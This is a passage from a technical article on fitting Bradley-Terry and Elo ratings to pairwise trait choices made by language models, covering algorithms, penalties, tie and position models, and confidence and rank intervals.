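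As data accumulate, the fit converges on the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, and weight each pair by how often it is compared.

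### The iterative algorithms

The fitting condition has no general solution in closed form, because each trait's worth depends on all the others. Zermelo rearranged it into a rule that can be applied repeatedly:

new πᵢ = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

The steps are:

1. Set every worth to 1.
2. Calculate a new worth for the first trait from its wins and the current worths.
3. Do the same for each of the other traits in turn, always using the latest worths.
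4. Repeat the whole pass until the ratings stop changing.

In the four-trait example, methodical's first update is 106 / (3 × 45/2) = 1.57, still far from its final lead.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, groups the terms of the same condition differently:

new πᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ × πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

The numerator is a weighted count of i's wins, with wins over strong opponents counting more, and the denominator is a weighted count of its losses, with losses to weak opponents counting more. When all worths start equal, methodical's first update is its ratio of wins to losses, 106/29 = 3.66. The table shows the ratings after each pass, in the order methodical, supportive, poetic, arrogant.

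| Pass | Zermelo's rule | Newman's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1084, 1051, 988, 877 | 1139, 1068, 968, 824 |
| 2 | 1124, 1065, 972, 839 | 1181, 1063, 937, 819 |
| 3 | 1146, 1068, 958, 828 | 1181, 1060, 940, 819 |

Newman's rule reaches the final ratings in three passes, while Zermelo's still rates "methodical" 35 points too low. In Newman's tests on simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's rule took 1,270 passes on average and Newman's took 12. On real data without ties, Newman's rule needed 3 to 41 times fewer passes. Both rules give the same ratings, so the choice hardly matters for a single fit of 144 traits. The extra speed is more useful when a researcher refits the ratings thousands of times to estimate their uncertainty.

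Newman's rule needs the one-at-a-time updates in step 3. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that it may never converge if all the worths are updated at once. This can happen with just two traits. If methodical beats supportive 30 times in 45, Newman's rule sets methodical's worth to twice supportive's, and supportive's to half of methodical's. Updating both at once from 1 and 1 gives 2 and 0.5, then returns to 1 and 1, and repeats forever. Updating them in turn gives the correct answer, 2 and 1, in a single pass.

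### When no finite ratings exist

Ford's condition for finite ratings is that a chain of wins leads from every trait to every other. It fails if any trait always wins or always loses, but it can also fail when every trait has both wins and losses. Suppose methodical and supportive win every choice against poetic and arrogant, while the two traits within each group each win some choices against the other. Widening the gap between the two groups' ratings then always improves the fit.

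Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recommend checking the condition before fitting. They treat each win as an arrow from winner to loser and put two traits in the same group if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. Rating gaps within a group are finite. If paths lead only from one group to another, the fitted probability that a trait in the first group beats one in the second is 1. If no path leads either way, the data don't determine that probability. Without this check, the only sign of a problem may be that the program stopped at its maximum number of passes, and the ratings will depend on where it stopped.

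The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which subtracts (λ/2) × Σ sᵢ² from the log-likelihood. As Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explains, this is the same as assuming in advance that the strengths come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The fitting condition then becomes

observed wins − expected wins = λ × sᵢ

so a trait above the average is expected to win slightly less often than it did, and a trait below the average slightly more often. Newman prefers a different prior, which amounts to giving each trait one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent.

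The penalty has little effect on a trait with a mixed record of wins and losses. With λ = 1, the default in scikit-learn, the rating for methodical falls from 1181 to about 1174. The penalty shrinks ratings more when there are fewer choices, so it affects two profiles differently if they are built from different amounts of data.

When a trait wins or loses every choice, the penalty determines its rating. Suppose the trait "arrogant" had lost all 135 of its choices and the other results were unchanged. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) used the weakest penalty in this table to rate language models from a judge's verdicts.

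| Method | Supportive's lead over arrogant (points) |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Infinite |
| Kargi and Salinas's penalty (λ = 0.02) | 1,260 |
| One imaginary win and loss per trait | 880 |
| Ridge penalty with λ = 1 | 680 |

All four rows use the same choices. ValueArena (2026), a website that ranks language models by how well their replies fit written descriptions of a character, also uses a ridge penalty and warns that the penalty doesn't pull contestants with a perfect record to "any principled value". A researcher should state the penalty and mark every trait with a perfect record. The data support claims about where those traits rank, such as "below all the others", but not about how far they are from the other traits.

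### Position, unclear replies and random choices

The basic Bradley-Terry model leaves out several things that affect trait choices. The language model being tested may favour the trait listed first, the judge may be unable to classify a reply, and some labels may be close to random. An extended formula can account for each of these.

For position bias, Butler and Whelan give a version that multiplies the worth of the first-listed trait by a common factor γ:

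P(i over j, with i listed first) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

In the logistic regression, this means including an intercept equal to ln γ. If γ is 1.5, methodical's odds against supportive are 3 to 1 when it is listed first and 1.33 to 1 when it is listed second. It wins 66% of the choices averaged over both orders, and a fit without the position term would put the gap at 116 points instead of 120. Balanced orders therefore remove most of the error, and the extra term mainly shows how large the bias is. If the bias differs between traits, each trait can have one strength for first place and another for second, which doubles the number of strengths to estimate.

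Estimating γ also requires some variation in the order in which traits are listed. If methodical and supportive were always listed first against poetic and arrogant, and always won, we couldn't tell whether the model preferred those traits or preferred whichever trait came first. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) shows that the estimated position effect is infinite in this case.

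If the judge may answer "unclear", the researcher can treat that label as a tie. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a model for ties in 1970:

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(unclear) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

The number ν sets how common ties are. When ν is 0.5, two equal traits tie 20% of the time and a pair with odds of 8 to 1 ties 14% of the time. Among the replies that the judge classifies, the odds are still πᵢ to πⱼ. ValueArena uses this model. Kargi and Salinas follow a simpler method that counts a tie as half a win for each side. It usually preserves the order of the traits but shrinks the gaps between their ratings. With ν at 0.5, it would reduce the gap between methodical and supportive from 120 points to 96.

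Davidson's formula may not suit trait choices well, because it makes ties depend only on how close two traits are in strength. A judge will often struggle to tell methodical from systematic but would rarely confuse formal with playful, even though both pairs may be equally close in strength. If the unclear replies come mostly from near-synonyms, the tie rate reflects the wording of the list more than the tested model's indifference, so this is worth checking before fitting the tie term.

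Random choices need a different formula. If a share ε of the labels has nothing to do with the traits' strengths, then

P(i over j) = (1 − ε) × πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) + ε/2

A judge that mislabels one reply in ten has the same effect as an ε of 0.2, because half of the random labels are correct by chance. If the tested model sometimes picks by position alone, the formula can account for this by replacing ε/2 with ε × b, where b is the share of those picks that go to the first-listed trait.

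Random labels compress large gaps more than small ones. With ε at 0.2, odds of 2 to 1 look like a gap of 95 points instead of 120, and odds of 8 to 1 look like 253 instead of 361. In the four-trait example, the three neighbouring gaps would add up to 285 points, but comparing methodical and arrogant directly would give only 253. The Bradley-Terry model would appear to fail even though a single ranking governs all the non-random choices.

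The random share, ε, is hard to estimate from the choices alone. When all the pairs are fairly even, a large ε with wide gaps in strength predicts nearly the same results as a small ε with narrow gaps. Only very lopsided pairs can distinguish the two, because the weaker trait still wins about ε/2 of the time however far apart the strengths are. The likelihood may also have more than one peak in this version, so the researcher should start the fit from several points. It is better to have people label a sample of replies, use those labels to estimate the judge's error rate, and fix that part of ε in advance. A mixture of several real rankings can look similar to random noise, but it needs a different model.

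### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed another model of paired comparisons in 1927. In each trial, every trait has a momentary appeal equal to its strength plus some random noise, and the trait with the greater appeal wins. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, which gives

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(vᵢ + vⱼ))

where μ is a trait's average appeal, v is the variance of its noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the usual version all the variances are equal. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same description with a different kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, which makes the difference between two appeals follow a logistic curve. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* places both models in one family, based on a race to score r points. With r = 1 the race gives the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows it approaches Thurstone's.

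The two curves have almost the same shape over the range that matters for most traits. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar, as they are in the four-trait example. A Thurstone fit with equal variances predicts 29.8 wins for methodical over supportive, 35.9 over poetic and 40.3 over arrogant, and the actual counts are 30, 36 and 40. It would take tens of thousands of choices to tell the two models apart on traits like these.

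The two models differ more for traits that are far apart. If each trait in a ranked list beats the next at odds of 2 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives odds of 64 to 1 for traits six steps apart, so the weaker trait wins 1.5% of the time. Thurstone's model gives odds of about 200 to 1, so the weaker trait wins 0.5% of the time. Either model is adequate for ordering the traits in a typical profile, but the choice matters when a researcher uses ratings to predict pairs that were never compared, or when a few surprising wins by very unpopular traits affect the fit. Thurstone's model has thinner tails and gives such wins a much lower probability, so they pull the ratings closer together.

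Letting each trait have its own variance makes a bigger difference. Poetic might suit a request for a wedding toast very well and a question about tax very badly, so its appeal would vary more than methodical's. Suppose methodical, supportive and poetic have average appeals of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. Methodical then beats supportive 76% of the time but beats poetic only 69%, even though poetic has the lowest average appeal. No set of Bradley-Terry strengths can produce this pattern, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

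Unequal variances can't produce a cycle if the noise is normal and independent, because the trait with the higher average wins more than half the time. Other kinds of noise can produce one. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with different numbers on their faces. Each die beats the next one with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first with the same probability.

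The extra variances nearly double the number of quantities to estimate, and the likelihood may have more than one peak. They are worth trying on a dense run of about 20 traits if some trait's results are consistently closer to 50–50 than its rating predicts. In a broad run with only two choices per pair, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is the better starting point.

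## Using Elo updates instead

Both published trait studies report Elo scores, but "Elo" can refer to a scale or to a procedure. The scale works with any fitting method. ValueArena, for example, fits Bradley-Terry strengths to all its judgments at once (a batch fit) and then converts them to Elo points. The procedure goes through the choices one at a time and adjusts two ratings after each. This suits chess, where players' strength changes and new results arrive every day. A language model's traits don't change during a test, and in that case the procedure has drawbacks that a batch fit avoids.

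### One gradient step per choice

Every trait starts with the same rating, usually 1000. When trait i meets trait j, the Elo update first calculates i's expected score from the current ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry win probability. The update then compares it with the result S, which is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost:

new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + K × (S − E)

new Rⱼ = Rⱼ − K × (S − E)

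The K-factor scales how much the ratings change after each choice. An upset changes them more than an expected win does. The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at its starting value.

The same rule follows from the Bradley-Terry likelihood. For a single choice, the slope of the log-likelihood is S − E with respect to i's strength and −(S − E) with respect to j's. A gradient step changes each strength by its slope times a step size η, which raises the probability of the observed result. Multiplying the strengths by 173.7 converts them to points and gives the Elo update, with K = 173.7 × η. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin) gives the customary step size as 0.06 to 0.23, which corresponds to a K of 10 to 40.

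A batch fit adds up the slopes from all the choices and stops when every trait's total is zero. The Elo update uses the slope from one choice at a time, so its final ratings depend on the order of the choices.

### What K does to the ratings

Suppose methodical and supportive both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. Each has an expected score of 0.5 in the first choice, so if methodical wins it, methodical rises to 1016 and supportive falls to 984. Supportive's expected score in the second choice is then 0.454, and its win earns 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points. The final ratings are 998.5 for methodical and 1001.5 for supportive. Whichever trait wins last finishes ahead, even though each won once and a batch fit would put both at 1000.

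In long runs, each new choice reduces the influence of earlier ones on a trait's rating. With K at 32 and evenly matched traits, a choice loses half its influence after about 15 more choices involving that trait. The rating therefore keeps fluctuating, however many choices the researcher collects.

The size of this lasting noise comes from balancing two effects. Suppose a trait's rating is e points too high, and let v be p(1 − p) for its next choice. The expected score is then too high by about v × e / 173.7, so the update pulls the rating back by K times that amount on average. This reduces the squared error by about 2Kv × e² / 173.7. The luck of the individual result adds K²v to the squared error. The two effects cancel when

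e² = 173.7 × K / 2 ≈ 87K

The standard deviation of each rating is therefore about √(87K) points, or 53 for K = 32 and 19 for K = 4. Because v cancels, the result is the same for even and lopsided pairs. The formula relies on a list long enough for the errors of a trait's opponents to average out, and on steps small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.

The errors in two traits' ratings combine, so the gap between the ratings has a standard deviation of √(174K), or 75 points at K = 32. If the true gap is 50 points, the weaker trait will end up with the higher rating about a quarter of the time, even after a million choices.

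A smaller K reduces the noise but makes the ratings move away from 1000 more slowly. For evenly matched traits, each choice closes about K/695 of the remaining distance to the correct rating. At K = 1, a trait needs about 700 choices to cover 63% of the distance. The table uses the average number of choices per trait in the studies by Krishna and colleagues (142) and Maiya and colleagues (347).

| K | Lasting noise per rating (points) | Choices per trait to cover 63% | Covered after 142 choices | Covered after 347 choices |
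|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 695 | 18% | 39% |
| 4 | 19 | 174 | 56% | 86% |
| 16 | 37 | 43 | 96% | over 99% |
| 32 | 53 | 22 | over 99% | over 99% |

At K = 1, a trait that belongs at 1181 would reach only about 1071 after 347 choices. Lopsided pairs make progress slower still.

A batch fit avoids this compromise. With 347 choices per trait, its standard error is about 19 points. Elo updates at K = 4 have the same lasting noise, but they also leave the ratings 14% short of the values they are approaching. At K = 32, a single pass of Elo updates is only as precise as a batch fit to about 43 choices per trait.

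### Averaging over shuffled orders

Elo ratings can change when the same matches are processed in a different order. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Elo Uncovered* by simulating 1,000 matches between two models and shuffling the results, restarting both ratings at 1400 for each order. They tried K-factors of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and between 1 and 10,000 shuffles. When the better model won 51% or 55% of matches, a single order often gave unstable rankings, especially at high K. Averaging over at least 100 orders stabilized the ratings, and this was their main recommendation.

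They describe ratings as highly stable once the better model wins 60% of matches. That seems optimistic for a single order at K = 32. A 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point gap, and with noise of 75 points the worse model would still finish ahead about one time in six.

A second simulation shows which problems averaging can fix. Model A beat B with probability 0.75, and B beat C with the same probability. Each probability corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, which multiply to 9 to 1 for A over C, so A should lead C by 382 points.

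| K | A's lead over C, one order | A's lead over C, average of 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 267 |
| 16 | 483 | 376 |

At K = 16, a single order overshot by about 100 points, while the average over orders was close to the correct value. The standard errors Boubdir and colleagues report imply that each rating varied by about 30 points between orders. The derivation above predicts the same figure when adjusted for a list of three items. At K = 1, averaging made almost no difference because every order left the ratings well short of their correct values.

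Slow updates can reverse a ranking. In another scenario, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, so B should rank slightly above C. At K = 1, C averaged 19 points above B over 100 orders. B had lost points to A, whose rating was still too low for those losses to be expected, while C had never faced A. At K = 16, B averaged 8 points above C, close to the correct 7. Random pairing in a long list of traits reduces this risk because every trait faces many of the same opponents.

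Boubdir and colleagues found a similar pattern in human judgments of answers to 400 prompts. Two models from the Flan family, with win rates of 64% and 36%, kept the same ranking across the settings. Two from the Dolly family, at 51% and 49%, had volatile ratings with a single ordering of the comparisons and steadier ones after 100 shuffles at fairly small K-factors. The researchers suggest a smaller K for close contests and a larger one for clear winners, but a trait list contains both, so no single K suits every pair.

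Averaging ratings over shuffled orders is also standard in some psychological work. The *EloChoice tutorial*, which covers software for rating stimuli such as pictures by attractiveness, recommends it because order can affect the ratings, at least in small data sets. With enough shuffles and a K large enough for the ratings to converge, the average comes close to the batch fit. At K = 32, the gaps between ratings are still about 4% too wide because the win-probability curve isn't a straight line. Shrinking K over repeated passes through the data also leads to the batch solution. Logistic regression gives the batch ratings more directly than either method.

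### Why Elo can still predict well

Tang, Wang and Jin asked whether Elo is still useful when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. They used eight data sets: chess, Go, Scrabble, tennis, Renju (a five-in-a-row board game), the video game StarCraft, Hearthstone deck types, and votes comparing language models on Chatbot Arena.

First, Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model. They split each data set in half at random, estimated ratings from one half, and used the other half to check whether adding those ratings as extra predictors improved on an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. If the model were right, the extra predictors would help only by chance. The test rejected the model for six data sets but not for Hearthstone or Chatbot Arena. For those two, they designed other predictors that could detect cyclic patterns, and the test then rejected the model in both cases. The evidence was weakest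 for Chatbot Arena, with a p-value of 0.001. Trying a second test makes a false rejection more likely, but doubling the p-value to account for this gives 0.002, which is still significant.

A statistical test that rejects the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show that the model is badly wrong. Chatbot Arena had about 1.5 million votes, enough to detect tiny departures from it. In games, players' skills also change, and strong players tend to meet strong opponents.

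They then used several methods to predict each result from the earlier ones. Elo keeps one number per player. Elo2k gives each player several numbers, which lets it represent cycles, and the pairwise method tracks a separate win rate for every pair. The table gives each method's average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.

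| Data set | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

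Elo beat Elo2k on four of the six sparse data sets. Elo2k did better than Elo on Go and slightly better on chess, but TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty, beat both methods. The richer methods did best on Hearthstone. They gained nothing on Chatbot Arena, despite the abundant data, because even the best Elo2k fit was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit. Bradley-Terry can therefore summarize data well even when a formal test rejects the model.

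Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the total loss into two parts. The misspecification error is the loss that would remain with the best fixed ratings, chosen with hindsight. The regret is the extra loss from learning the ratings along the way. For Elo, they prove that the average regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. The proof doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true or players' skills to stay constant. A richer model can have a lower misspecification error, but it has more parameters to fit, so its total loss is lower only with enough data.

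Their simulations support this explanation. They generated 100,000 games from preferences that had a true order but didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. With 1,000 players, Elo predicted better than the richer methods. With 100 players, each playing ten times as many games, the richer methods could predict better than Elo. When they also let players' strengths change and matched players of similar rank, Elo still predicted reasonably well, but Elo2k did much worse. In data from strategy games, generating ten times as many games with the same win probabilities also helped the richer methods relative to Elo.

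Across these experiments, richer models began to predict better than a single rating per player at roughly 1,000 games per listed player. The broad trait studies have far less data, with 71 choices per listed trait for Krishna and colleagues and 174 for Maiya and colleagues. One rating per trait is therefore a sensible way to predict the choices in those studies, even if the Bradley-Terry model isn't exactly right. A dense run of 20 traits with 96 choices per pair has 912 choices per listed trait, which is close to 1,000. A richer model may need fewer choices per trait to predict better there, because it has far fewer pairs to learn.

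These results support using one number per trait, but they don't show that the Elo update is better than a batch fit, because the tests compared simple models with complex ones at predicting the next game. Tang and colleagues also used a step size that shrank over time and tuned it for each data set, so their Elo ratings had much less lasting noise than a version with a constant K of 32. They note that, with unlimited data, their Elo ratings converge to the batch solution. Both methods then share the limits of the Bradley-Terry model, including the win-share theorem's dependence on how pairs are drawn.

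### Choosing a method for a trait profile

A batch fit should be the default for a trait profile because the tested model doesn't change between choices, so early choices are as informative as late ones. Elo updates, which give older choices less weight, make more sense for tracking a model during training, when older choices come from earlier versions of the model.

Batch fits need some care when data are very sparse. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users. The users' rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking under Elo with K = 32, but only 0.04 under Bradley-Terry fits to the same votes. Noise seems a likelier explanation for this gap than the paper's suggestion that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. The users averaged 59 queries each, spread over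 up to 20 models, so many models probably won or lost all of their few contests, and an unpenalised fit pushes such ratings towards plus or minus infinity. Elo's limited steps keep them near the starting value, much as a ridge penalty would. A penalised batch fit also prevents extreme ratings, and unlike Elo it doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

Anyone who publishes scores from Elo updates should state the K-factor, the starting value, the order of the choices and the number of shuffles averaged. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the first two (a K of 4 and a start of 1000) for their ranking of 12 language models by clinicians. They also fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which they consider more robust when some pairs have few comparisons, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the Elo ratings. This doesn't show that the gaps between ratings are the same size, because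 shrinking every gap by the same proportion leaves the correlation unchanged. With 1,571 votes, each model has about 262 comparisons on average, so a single pass at K = 4 would leave the Elo gaps at least a fifth too narrow.

Each of the two trait studies could have produced its scores with sequential updates or with a batch fit reported on the Elo scale. Maiya and colleagues cite Elo's 1978 book for their scores, but their main text doesn't report K, a starting value or an averaging method. Krishna and colleagues treat 1000 as the neutral score but also don't report K or an averaging method.

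Krishna and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an average score of 757 across 17 creative traits, such as poetic and playful. Each trait appeared in about 142 choices, so in a single pass at K = 4, a trait that started at 1000 and lost every time would fall only to about 800. They must therefore have used a larger K, more than one pass or a different fitting method. Both teams released their code, which should show how the ratings were fitted. Krishna and colleagues also released their data, so other researchers can refit the ratings in a batch and compare the gaps.

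## Uncertainty intervals for ratings and ranks

In the four-trait example, methodical leads supportive by 120 points, but another 270 choices from the same tested model would give a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true gap in 95% of repeated studies. Researchers compute the interval from a formula based on the likelihood or by refitting the ratings to resampled data.

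### Standard errors from the likelihood

The best-fitting strengths are at the peak of the log-likelihood. If the peak is sharp, a small change in a strength makes the recorded choices much less probable, so the estimate is precise. A flat peak means that many different strengths explain the choices almost equally well. The curvature at the peak measures its sharpness, and the standard error is one over the square root of the curvature.

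For the 45 choices between methodical and supportive alone, the curvature with respect to their rating gap is n × p(1 − p) = 45 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 10, so the gap's standard error is 1/√10 = 0.316 in log-odds, or 55 points. *CoArena* (2026), a design for ranking AI agents by people's votes, uses this formula to bound the 95% interval, which extends at least 681/√n points on either side after n direct comparisons. That minimum is 68 points after 100 comparisons and 22 after 1,000.

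With several traits, the curvature is a matrix. Each diagonal entry is the sum of n × p(1 − p) over all of a trait's opponents, and each off-diagonal entry is −n × p(1 − p) for that pair of traits.

| | Methodical | Supportive | Poetic | Arrogant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical | 21.6 | −10 | −7.2 | −4.4 |
| Supportive | −10 | 27.2 | −10 | −7.2 |
| Poetic | −7.2 | −10 | 27.2 | −10 |
| Arrogant | −4.4 | −7.2 | −10 | 21.6 |

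Inverting the matrix gives the variances and covariances of the strengths. Each row of the matrix sums to zero, so it has no inverse until we fix the zero point of the scale, and the standard error of each rating depends on which zero point we choose. With the same data, methodical's rating has a standard error of 28 points if we set the average strength to zero, but 48 points if we set arrogant's strength to zero. In the second case, arrogant's standard error is zero.

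The error of a difference between two traits is the same under every convention, so it is the one to report:

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

With the average at zero, the variances are 0.0266 for methodical and 0.0208 for supportive, and the covariance is −0.0058. The gap between the two ratings therefore has a variance of 0.059 and a standard error of 0.243, or 42 Elo points. The 95% interval is 120 ± 1.96 × 42, or roughly 38 to 203 points, which corresponds to the model choosing methodical over supportive between 55% and 76% of the time.

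| Pair | Gap | Error, direct choices only | Error, full fit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical over supportive | 120 | 55 | 42 | 38 to 203 |
| Supportive over poetic | 120 | 55 | 40 | 41 to 200 |
| Methodical over poetic | 241 | 65 | 44 | 154 to 328 |
| Methodical over arrogant | 361 | 82 | 48 | 267 to 456 |

The full fit is more precise because it adds indirect evidence from the other traits. For the gap between methodical and supportive, this evidence improves precision as much as about 31 extra direct choices would.

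The gain is real only if the Bradley-Terry model fits. In the cyclic version of the example, where poetic beats methodical, the fit puts methodical only 17 points ahead of supportive, with an interval from −58 to 92. But methodical won 30 of the 45 direct choices between them, which corresponds to a lead of 120 points, well outside that interval. Methodical's losses to poetic lowered its rating, so the extra evidence conflicts with the direct result.

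When win probabilities may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) recommends the robust or "sandwich" standard error, which remains valid in large samples even if they don't. It measures the noise from the squared differences between the actual results and the fitted probabilities, and puts that total between two copies of the inverted curvature matrix. In the cyclic example, the ordinary and robust errors are both about 38 points. The robust error measures only how precisely we know the best-fitting ratings, which can still describe the pairs poorly.

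### The bootstrap and what to resample

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation:

1. Draw 270 choices at random from the 270 recorded ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Refit the ratings to the resampled choices.
3. Record every gap of interest, and every trait's rank.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times.
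5. For each gap, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded values as the ends of the 95% interval.

If the choices are independent, the bootstrap interval should be close to the formula's interval. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a platform where scientists vote on AI answers, used 100 resamples, which is few for this purpose. With so few, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme refits on that side and typically shifts by about a quarter of a standard error from one run to the next, which is 11 points for the gap between methodical and supportive. With 2,000 resamples, the shift is under 3 points.

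Intervals for rarely chosen traits need care because a trait with only one win has no wins in 37% of resamples, and its rating in those refits depends entirely on the penalty.

The resampled units should be independent of one another, and single choices often aren't. For example, a message asking for a wedding toast favours the trait "poetic" in every choice that uses it. Another study might not have included that message, but resampling single choices doesn't account for this, because almost every resample contains several of the wedding-toast choices. ValueArena resamples individual judgments, and according to its documentation, the resulting intervals are too narrow when there are few scenarios (its term for the test prompts).

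The remedy is to resample whole messages and keep all the choices made on each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the cluster bootstrap. It also describes a more conservative version, the hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the groups and then the items within each group.

The more alike the choices on a message are, the more this widens the intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a range from each group counting as a single observation to grouping making no difference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked four language models by the research proposals they wrote for 200 sets of papers, with six comparisons per set. Resampling whole sets gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

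The difference can be much larger when a study reuses a few messages many times. In the earlier example, reusing five messages reduced 45 direct choices to the equivalent of 13 independent ones. Estimated from the direct choices alone, the gap between methodical and supportive has an error of 101 points instead of 55, and its interval includes zero.

The sandwich formula also has a clustered version, which adds up the residuals within each message before squaring them. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grouped judgments by prompt this way, and in simulations its 95% intervals contained the true win probability 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. The method needs many groups. *CoArena* publishes no interval unless the number of groups exceeds the number of strengths, and by that rule a profile of 144 traits would need more than 144 different messages. The cluster bootstrap is also unreliable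 with few groups, and five messages are too few for either method.

A researcher can also resample whole pairs of traits, keeping all the choices for each pair. This method treats the selection of pairs as random and shows how much the ratings depend on odd pairs such as concise and verbose. It suits a long list of traits in which only some pairs were compared. With the six pairs of the four-trait example, about one resample in 15 would leave the comparison graph in separate pieces.

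Resampling individual choices is adequate if every trial has its own message, as in the broad trait studies. If messages repeat, the resampling unit should be the message.

### Intervals for ranks

A trait's rank depends on every other trait's rating as well as its own. To find the range of ranks it could hold, we start with an interval for the difference between its rating and that of every other trait. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of traits clearly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of traits minus the number clearly below it.

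Calling one trait clearly stronger than another requires a stricter standard than the usual 1.96 standard errors, because there are so many pairs to compare. If all 144 traits were equally strong, about 515 of the 10,296 gaps between them would still look significant at the 5% level by chance. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by drawing many random sets of errors from the estimated covariance matrix and recording the largest error in any gap, measured in standard errors, for each set. They then replace 1.96 with the 95th percentile of these maxima, so that all the intervals hold at once with 95% confidence.

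For four traits, the multiplier is about 2.57. The interval for methodical over supportive widens to roughly 12 to 229 points, and the intervals for all six gaps stay above zero, so the data support the complete order. For 144 traits with equal errors, the multiplier is about 4.46. The smallest gap that counts as clear rises from 52 to 118 points with 25,000 choices, and from 81 to 184 points with 10,256 choices.

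Rank intervals are usually widest in the middle of the list, where ratings are close together and a small error moves a trait past many others. Suppose the ratings of 144 traits follow a bell curve around 1000 with a standard deviation of 150 points, and the study has 25,000 choices.

| Rating | Approximate rank | Possible ranks, uncorrected | Possible ranks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 4 | 2 to 7 | 1 to 16 |
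| 1150 | 24 | 14 to 37 | 6 to 60 |
| 1000 | 72 | 53 to 92 | 32 to 113 |

These ratings are invented, but real rankings show the same pattern. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) analysed countries' results in the PISA school tests with *csranks*, a software package for rank intervals. Germany, in the middle of the list, could have ranked from 7th to 24th, while the intervals for Mexico and Chile were very narrow. Ranks at the top of a list can also be uncertain. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026, the first-placed model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had possible ranks from 1 to 29.

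The correction can be milder if the researcher cares about only one trait and named it in advance, because it only has to cover that trait's 143 gaps. Chetverikov and colleagues also describe stepwise methods that narrow the ranges without weakening the guarantee. These accept the clearest gaps first, then apply a smaller multiplier to the rest.

Checking whether the intervals of two ratings overlap is a common shortcut, but a poor test of any one pair. *Chatbot Arena* ranks models by overlap, using intervals widened to cover all the ratings at once. If each rating has an error of 19 points, a gap of 52 points is significant on its own, but the two intervals overlap until the gap reaches 73, even without this widening.

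*CoArena* repeatedly draws each rating at random from its own interval, re-ranks the list and reports the middle 95% of each agent's positions. In its example of five agents and 211 votes, the top two have overlapping intervals, yet the leader comes first in 97.3% of draws. The method ignores the covariance between ratings. In a short, evenly paired list, this understates the uncertainty in the gaps between ratings, although *CoArena* describes it as erring on the side of caution. For example, ignoring the covariance between methodical and supportive would cut the error of their gap from 42 points to 38. With 144 evenly paired traits, the effect is negligible.

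### Reporting tiers

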